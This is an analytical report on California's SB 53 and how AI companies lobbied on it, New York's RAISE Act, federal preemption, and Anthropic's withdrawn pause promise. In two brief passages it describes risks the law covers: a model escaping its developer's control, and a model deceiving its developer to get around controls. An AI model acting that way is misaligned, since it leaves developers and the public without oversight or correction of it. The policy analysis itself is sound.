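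SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

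A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses independent evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks from models the company uses internally. But the law doesn't set a standard for any of these practices, so a company could apparently comply by describing weak ones.

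When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how much independent evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

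All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The theft of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could steal one and the developer might not have to tell California. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

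The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gives Anthropic's annual revenue run rate as $7 billion by October, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would not outweigh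 a substantial commercial advantage.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations costing over $100 million | Same compute threshold; full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety document | Written before training; reasonable care required | Published framework that the company must follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; summaries of risk assessments published |
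| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
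| When the state can fine | After harm or under an imminent threat | As soon as a large developer breaks a duty |

SB 53 asks less of developers in nearly every respect, but it lets California seek a fine before any harm occurs. This limited pre-harm enforcement is similar to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but not for choosing a weak one.

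The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year to enforce the bill, and could not do so without new money.

### When Anthropic endorsed the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late, after legislators had weakened it. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, but Wiener added the transparency duties only in July, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. In late August, Stanford Law School (2025) still listed independent audits among the bill's requirements.

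The amendments of 5 September removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. The Assembly committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns but did not identify who had asked for each one.

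Anthropic announced its support three days later. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). So Anthropic backed a bill whose costs had just fallen and which had a good chance of passing.

Anthropic still took some risk in backing SB 53. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, and had not said what he would do with this one, and the main trade groups remained opposed. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53 and that its support might help persuade the governor. Anthropic urged California to pass the bill, whereas in 2024 it had stopped short of asking Newsom to sign SB 1047.

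### Anthropic's argument for a level playing field

Anthropic (2025) wrote that, as models grew more powerful, laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to keep up with competitors. It said SB 53 would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Altman hadn't made this argument to the Senate in 2023, and Anthropic had only come close to making it in its earlier proposals. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, also said the bill would create a "level playing field" by turning voluntary commitments into law.

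Anthropic was making a prediction, and it gave no example of a company that had already cut back its disclosures under competitive pressure. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier". Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had published its tests while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do the same. On this account, careful companies had not yet lost much business by disclosing.

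The prediction could still be right. A company loses little by publishing test results that show nothing alarming. But if the results show that a model could help someone build a weapon, publishing them might frighten customers or delay the release, and a rival that kept quiet would avoid both. The temptation to disclose less would therefore grow as models became more dangerous.

The bill added little to what Anthropic was already doing. The company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and Amodei said the same about testing and disclosure. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, agreed that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it was sacrificing profit. A firm that cared only about profit would also support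 a rule that cost it almost nothing and stopped its rivals from saving money by doing less safety work. In the two-firm example at the start of this report, a firm that already runs the safety programme pays nothing extra when the law requires it, and no longer risks its profit falling from 40 to 17 if its rival drops the programme.

However, a rule that changes little for a company today can restrict it later. Without SB 53, Anthropic could have stopped publishing its test results at any time. SB 53 requires it to keep publishing them and makes it illegal to secretly ignore its framework. A company that expected to want more secrecy in a year or two would have had a reason to stay silent about the bill, so the endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic either didn't expect to want more secrecy or was willing to give it up.

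SB 53 still lets a large developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers, employees and legislators can then see the change and object to it, but the law doesn't give the attorney general the power to refuse it.

SB 53 also levels the playing field only for disclosure. A careful company might spend heavily on safeguards while its rival publishes a thin framework, follows it and releases its models sooner. Anthropic warned of this in October 2024, but the law leaves the quality of frameworks mostly to public pressure.

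Anthropic listed three ways to improve the bill later. It worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. It did not list independent audits, although legislators had removed them the week before and Anthropic had once asked for some way to verify what companies said. It praised the experts' principle of "trust but verify" and argued that disclosure would put it into practice, but disclosure mostly gives the public more company statements without a way to check them. Under the final law, verification depends on whistleblowers and whatever the attorney general can discover.

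SB 53 went further than the outline Anthropic had published in July. It covered some cyberattacks, required companies to report incidents and to tell the state about risks from internal use, and gave them no 30-day period to correct violations. Anthropic's support for a bill with burdens it had not proposed counts modestly in its favour.

Anthropic preferred a federal law to what it called a patchwork of state regulations, but it wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and supported SB 53 as an interim measure. In 2024 OpenAI had cited its own preference for federal rules as a reason to oppose a state bill. Anthropic still wanted one uniform standard eventually, so its support for SB 53 did not commit it to floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

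### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written to Newsom on 11 August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat developers as complying with its requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had just agreed to sign. Under his proposal, a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed AI Safety Institute), would also be enough. The letter did not mention SB 53.

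Lehane had a reasonable case for avoiding duplication. The Code already asked companies for a safety framework and incident reports, and writing a second version for California would not make anyone safer. He also argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state couldn't, because some tests require classified information.

But his proposal would have excused companies from more than duplicate paperwork. As he worded it, a company could qualify just by signing, even if it broke its promises. California could not have used its own law against that company, though Europe could still punish it for breaking European rules. Companies also give their safety frameworks to regulators privately under the Code, as Wiener's office pointed out, while SB 53 requires companies to publish them. A federal agreement would have qualified in place of the Code, so a company could have avoided California's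 disclosure rules altogether by taking part in voluntary national security tests.

The law Newsom signed contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may let a company meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it is at least roughly as strict as California's rules. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. The option avoids much of the duplication that worried Lehane without letting a company escape enforcement by signing an agreement. The law has no similar option for its rules on safety frameworks or whistleblowers.

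Lehane also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law that critics blame for slowing construction in the state. The concern was fair in general, but it didn't fit SB 53, which exempted start-ups that trained smaller models and would soon relieve most others of its main duties. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation with Askell, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally", AiNews reported. (When OpenAI later proposed strengthening SB 53, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that the extra costs could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller competitors.)

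After Newsom signed the bill, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments about harmonising it with other standards. OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, although it had formally opposed SB 1047. But the main change Lehane requested would have let OpenAI avoid most of the law's duties, so Kwon understated what the letter asked for.

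### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the trade groups

Anthropic is the only large frontier developer listed among the bill's supporters or opponents in the Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on neither list. Their absence is hard to interpret. Google and Microsoft already published safety frameworks and may have found the bill tolerable, or they may have been content to let their trade associations object.

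Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53 outright. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

Those three groups complained that the bill exempted small developers, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model and giving the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example. The experts' report also cautioned against using a company's size as the threshold, because this might miss important developers and catch large firms that were only experimenting with AI. Legislators partly addressed the objection by keeping some basic duties for smaller companies whose models exceed the compute threshold.

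The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. The fine has to reflect the severity of the violation, so a small error should not cost $1 million, though the law doesn't specify lower amounts for lesser violations. A 60-day grace period would have let a company delay publishing until the attorney general complained, then comply without paying a fine. The groups thought 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident, but the law allows a company to amend its report later.

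They also worried that confidential reports about models in internal use would attract hackers and foreign governments. This risk is real, and the law addresses it by limiting who in the state government can read the reports and exempting them from public-records requests.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that was one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Calvin waited until 10 October, after the bill had become law, to publish his account because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Calvin believed OpenAI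 was using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, which he said betrayed its non-profit mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Kwon wrote that this brief, together with funding that Encode had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company, and Kwon noted that subpoenas are a routine way to gather information in a lawsuit. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

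OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk. He owned a competing AI company, and Encode had entered the case on his side. In the subpoena, OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*.

But according to Calvin, OpenAI also asked for all his private communications about SB 53. If Musk was directing Encode's work, those messages might show it, but OpenAI could have learned the same thing from a narrower request about Musk. Otherwise, communications about a transparency bill have little to do with whether OpenAI may restructure. Kwon published an excerpt of the subpoena that he said contained every document request, and denied that the story was as Calvin had presented it.

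The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also supported SB 53, received a subpoena too. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. He added that he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that insurers then refused to cover the group, in at least one case because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. It also reported that a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek information about Musk's plans was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was asking for.

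Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could have engaged with SB 53 more productively. Like the OpenAI staff who backed SB 1047, Achiam had something to lose by speaking, so his criticism is better evidence than a competitor's would be.

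This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to stop the bill. Encode refused to hand over any documents, said OpenAI had not replied, and kept working until the bill passed. But a group with three employees can't easily bear the cost of a subpoena from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whatever the company intended. OpenAI could have limited its questions to Musk's money and influence. Because it also asked about SB 53, Calvin's suspicion was reasonable.

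### David Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was replying to an essay that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had posted about his fear of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

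The accusation rests on the theory of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic would frighten the public into demanding strict rules, then comply easily because it already had the staff and procedures, while smaller competitors struggled. Fortune (2026) described Sacks repeating this argument the following August, with open-source models among the supposed victims.

Amodei replied on 21 October that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had supported the exemption and "proposed an early version of it". He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. In September he had told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

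The exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei said. A company with less revenue still has duties if it trains a model above the compute threshold:

| Developer | Main duties | SB 53's fines |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁶ calculations | None | No |
| Above 10²⁶, revenue up to $500 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports, honesty about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | No |
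| Above 10²⁶, revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus a framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use and an anonymous reporting channel | Up to $1 million per violation |

The exemption still rebuts most of the accusation as it applies to SB 53. The bill's sponsors wrote that companies training such models were spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A start-up with that much money can afford to publish a model's release date and intended uses. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model seems to have no duties unless it uses enough computing power of its own to cross the threshold. SB 53 also does not require a licence to enter the market, the kind of barrier that George Stigler thought industries most wanted from the state.

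Amodei's point about customers is less convincing. Start-ups that buy Anthropic's models help its business, but a capture strategy would target start-ups that build competing models. But SB 53 exempts these competitors from its most demanding duties until their revenue passes $500 million, five times the $100 million that Anthropic had suggested as an example in July.

Open-source developers had less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. The new law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down a model, and Wiener's office said the law created no new liability for harm caused by AI. Meta can publish a model's weights under SB 53 as long as it also publishes the required reports.

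Another version of the accusation is harder to dismiss, because SB 53 burdens Anthropic, which already disclosed a lot, less than it burdens large companies that disclosed little. The Legislature found that not every developer was reporting enough. So Anthropic probably gained something relative to its less open rivals, but those rivals were large firms that could easily afford to write the reports. A rule that makes everyone disclose will always favour companies that already do, and a level playing field is meant to have this effect.

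However, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws, and Amodei's reply dealt mainly with SB 53. That law could become a model for stricter laws elsewhere that protect small companies less. But state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, on subjects far beyond frontier safety, and Sacks's post gave no evidence that Anthropic was behind most of them.

The quarrel also shows that endorsing SB 53 carried political risk. Complying with the bill was cheap for Anthropic, but offending the White House could have been expensive, because the company held a two-year defence agreement worth $200 million and wanted more federal customers. Amodei spent much of his statement listing where Anthropic agreed with the administration, and Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, publicly defended the company as "one of the good guys". Anthropic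 may not have expected such a fierce attack when it endorsed the bill, but it already knew from the moratorium fight that the administration disliked state AI laws. Taking that risk is better evidence that Anthropic believed in the bill than accepting the small cost of compliance.

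## December 2025 to August 2026: more state laws and a withdrawn promise to pause

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, two months after David Sacks accused Anthropic of causing a frenzy of state regulation. Eight days after the order, New York's governor signed a frontier safety law on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, and by May 2026 OpenAI was lobbying other large states to pass matching laws. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing models it could not make safe, citing competition as one reason.

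### Trump's order against state AI laws

A president can't repeal state AI laws, and although Congress could override them, the Senate had voted down a moratorium in July and supporters then failed to get one into the annual defence bill. Trump instead told federal agencies to pressure the states. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

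Trump also told Sacks and another adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would replace conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The draft had to leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules for data centres, and states' own use of AI, but not safety rules for frontier developers. The Commerce Department also had to look for state laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. These could include SB 53, which works mainly through disclosure.

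Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the order followed months of lobbying by AI companies led by OpenAI and Google, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The BBC's *Trump signs order to block states from enforcing own AI rules* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The lobbying is better evidence of what OpenAI and Google wanted than their silence that day, although the order, unlike OpenAI's March proposal, required nothing of the companies in return.

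National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) suggested that OpenAI may have weakened the legal case for the order before Trump signed it, because the company's March letter had acknowledged that preemption was a matter for Congress.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on the computing power.

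Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in June that the company had no official position on the bill, but he called it too broad and warned that it could endanger smaller companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. He also disliked the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the size of the fines, and the lack of a clear chance to fix a problem before the state acted. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that a company spending $100 million on computing power isn't small, that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a right to correct violations would make enforcement ineffective.

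Bores was right about small companies. Clark's complaint about unclear definitions was more reasonable, and Governor Kathy Hochul later made a similar one. But in June, Anthropic did not endorse a specific safety bill that had already passed both chambers. Clark said state laws should deal narrowly with transparency and that a single national rule would be best.

The sponsors thought the companies had already shown that they could comply. In August, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, Gounardes and Bores (2025) issued a joint statement arguing that this disproved the industry's claims about RAISE. (Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the state Senate.)

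A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky reported in December that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with that of California's SB 53. The sponsors got some of what she had proposed cutting restored.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first proposal | Final law |
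|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Specific safeguards | The developer's general approach | A detailed account of how the developer handles risks |
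| Incident reports | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model | Always reported | Reported if it causes death or injury | Reported if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the law otherwise follows California's closely, with a few important differences.

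The 72-hour deadline is weaker than it looks. The original bill required companies to report evidence that the risk of harm had increased. As San Francisco Public Press pointed out, the amended text requires most reports only after harm has occurred, so companies must report sooner but on fewer events. The revenue threshold also excludes developers that have raised billions from investors but sell little. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the original threshold would have covered more Chinese companies, since they generally have lower revenues.

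### Who wanted the changes

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". Many in the industry also wanted changes. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress had asked her to veto the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending in the state on bills like RAISE. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists while negotiating. A political committee that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund ran advertisements attacking Bores.

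David Dayen noted in The American Prospect that the trade group Tech:NYC, which wanted RAISE to look more like California's law, had held a fundraiser for Hochul, and that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had done the same. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. Money came from both sides, as Bores had raised about $250,000 for her. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. The industry got much of what it wanted, but some of the rewriting may have been the governor's own idea.

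None of these reports attributes a particular change to OpenAI or Anthropic. The amendments did address two of Clark's complaints by cutting the fines and narrowing the definition of an incident. After Hochul agreed to sign, both companies expressed support for the law and also asked for federal legislation, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The two companies gave up little by supporting RAISE. California already required large developers to publish a framework and report incidents, so a New York copy would be largely redundant, as Lapowsky observed. RAISE does let a second state punish violations, which matters if California's attorney general is short of money or staff. The new regulator can also write rules, which could make the law more demanding later. By supporting RAISE a week after Trump's order, the companies also contradicted his view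 that state AI laws threatened American innovation. But they did so only after the bill had lost its ban on unsafe releases and most of its fines.

The Carnegie Endowment concluded in February 2026 that California's and New York's laws had converged, and that the feared patchwork of state laws on frontier safety had not emerged. This weakens an argument that OpenAI had used against SB 1047 and that Trump used to justify his order. Supporters of preemption could answer that the two laws match only because the industry and the governor pushed for it. They would be partly right, but this also means states can avoid a patchwork without Congress taking away their powers.

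### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI turned this convergence into a strategy. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a Politico interview (Bordelon, 2026), describes how OpenAI's Chris Lehane planned to win over a "critical mass" of states while Congress was deadlocked. He wanted the big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", and called the plan reverse federalism. Illinois was his next target. He counted New York and California as successes, although in August 2025 he had asked Newsom to let companies skip most of the duties that became California's SB 53.

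On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda supporting SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois Senate Bill 315. The company asked Congress to base a federal framework on these state measures and to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models. It wanted a comprehensive federal framework, once passed, to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

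Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that if states added much more, the result would be "policy creep" and a patchwork, and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

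OpenAI had changed how it pursued preemption, but it has wanted uniform national rules since at least 2023 and still wants ceiling preemption. In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI argued that consistent federal guidelines would "level the playing field for start-ups". Anthropic had used the phrase about careless firms undercutting careful ones, while OpenAI used it about small firms struggling to follow many different rules.

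The legal requirements OpenAI would accept had changed more. In March 2025 it asked for relief from state safety rules in exchange for a voluntary federal programme. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory federal evaluations, and in July Lehane added independent audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. He also wrote that federal policy should try to prevent harm before it occurs instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. OpenAI did not ask for the government to have the power to block a release, so its proposal was still weaker than the licence Altman had proposed in 2023. But a federal law that set those requirements and barred states from going further would leave much more protection in place than the 2025 moratorium would have.

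OpenAI also had self-interested reasons for the change. It already had to obey SB 53, so similar laws in other states added little to its costs, and a group of matching laws would make it easier to oppose a stricter one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy* accused AI companies of working the referees. An ordinary company that expected regulation and wanted to settle for a tolerable version would behave the same way. The audits are harder to explain by self-interest, because OpenAI could have supported only SB 53 and RAISE.

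### Illinois audits and Utah's failed bill

Illinois SB 315 includes the independent audits that legislators had cut from SB 53. OpenAI's support for it is therefore a better test than its praise for the other two laws of whether the company accepts requirements beyond its current practice. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run, the company would risk legal trouble as well as embarrassment.

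The burden on developers depends on what auditors may examine. Lehane described the Illinois audits as "independent verification of key disclosures". This suggests that auditors would check whether a company's statements were true, not whether its safeguards were good enough. A developer with a weak safety framework could then pass by following it. Even so, Anthropic called for this kind of check in October 2024 and left it out of its own proposal in July 2025. OpenAI was lobbying in Illinois for a law it could accept, so its backing doesn't show that it would support an audit designed without its help. The audit requirement was still the most substantial obligation that OpenAI had backed in a state bill since Altman asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023.

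Utah's HB 286 came closer to testing whether companies would defend a state law against the White House. The bill, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, had the same computing power and revenue thresholds and 15-day incident reporting deadline as SB 53. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

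That article mentions no frontier developer on either side. The day after the White House sent its letter, Fox News published an opinion piece in which Lehane called the California and New York laws "landmark AI safety legislation" (Lehane (2026), in *AI raises the stakes for national security*). Praising laws that two Democratic governors had already signed was safer than defending a Republican's bill that the administration was trying to stop. OpenAI may also have disliked the bill's extra provisions. The White House's opposition does show a problem with reverse federalism, since matching SB 53 was not enough to protect a state bill from the administration.

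### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic retained this promise when it revised the policy in 2024.

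Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The industry list is stricter. At the highest capability level, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even spies from a leading state could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry list on its own.

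Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. The first two promises below concern "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
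| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. In the two-firm example at the start of this report, it promises to be careful if its rival is, which would earn it 40 instead of the 57 it could get by cheating, but not if its rival is careless, when being careful would reduce its profit from 34 to 17. This is a reasonable way to avoid exploitation, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and admits that it will often lack the information to know. A single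 careless competitor, perhaps in another country, would release it from the second promise.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results arrived. The company applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade anyone else to act.

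The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models became very capable and help impose safeguards on everyone. The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

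The second and third reasons explain why keeping the old promise might have meant a very long pause, but not why such a pause would be a mistake. Anthropic's argument for that was about competition. It said that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

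Anthropic's reversal strongly supports the premise of a level-playing-field appeal, that competition can push companies to cut back on safety. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had no example of a laboratory doing this. Five months later, it gave up its own best-known safety promise and said that rivals were part of the reason, even though it had advertised its caution for years and the decision did some harm to its reputation. If Anthropic could not keep such a promise, there is little reason to expect a less cautious company to do so.

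But a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient promise would also blame its competitors. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had met its existing safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", so competition had not yet forced it to choose between safety and survival. It could have waited until that happened and then explained publicly why it was breaking the promise. Anthropic answers that it preferred to be open about the problem before reaching the higher levels, and that it could instead have quietly defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. That openness counts in its favour, but the company also made the decision when no particular model was at stake and critics would have found it hardest to demand a pause.

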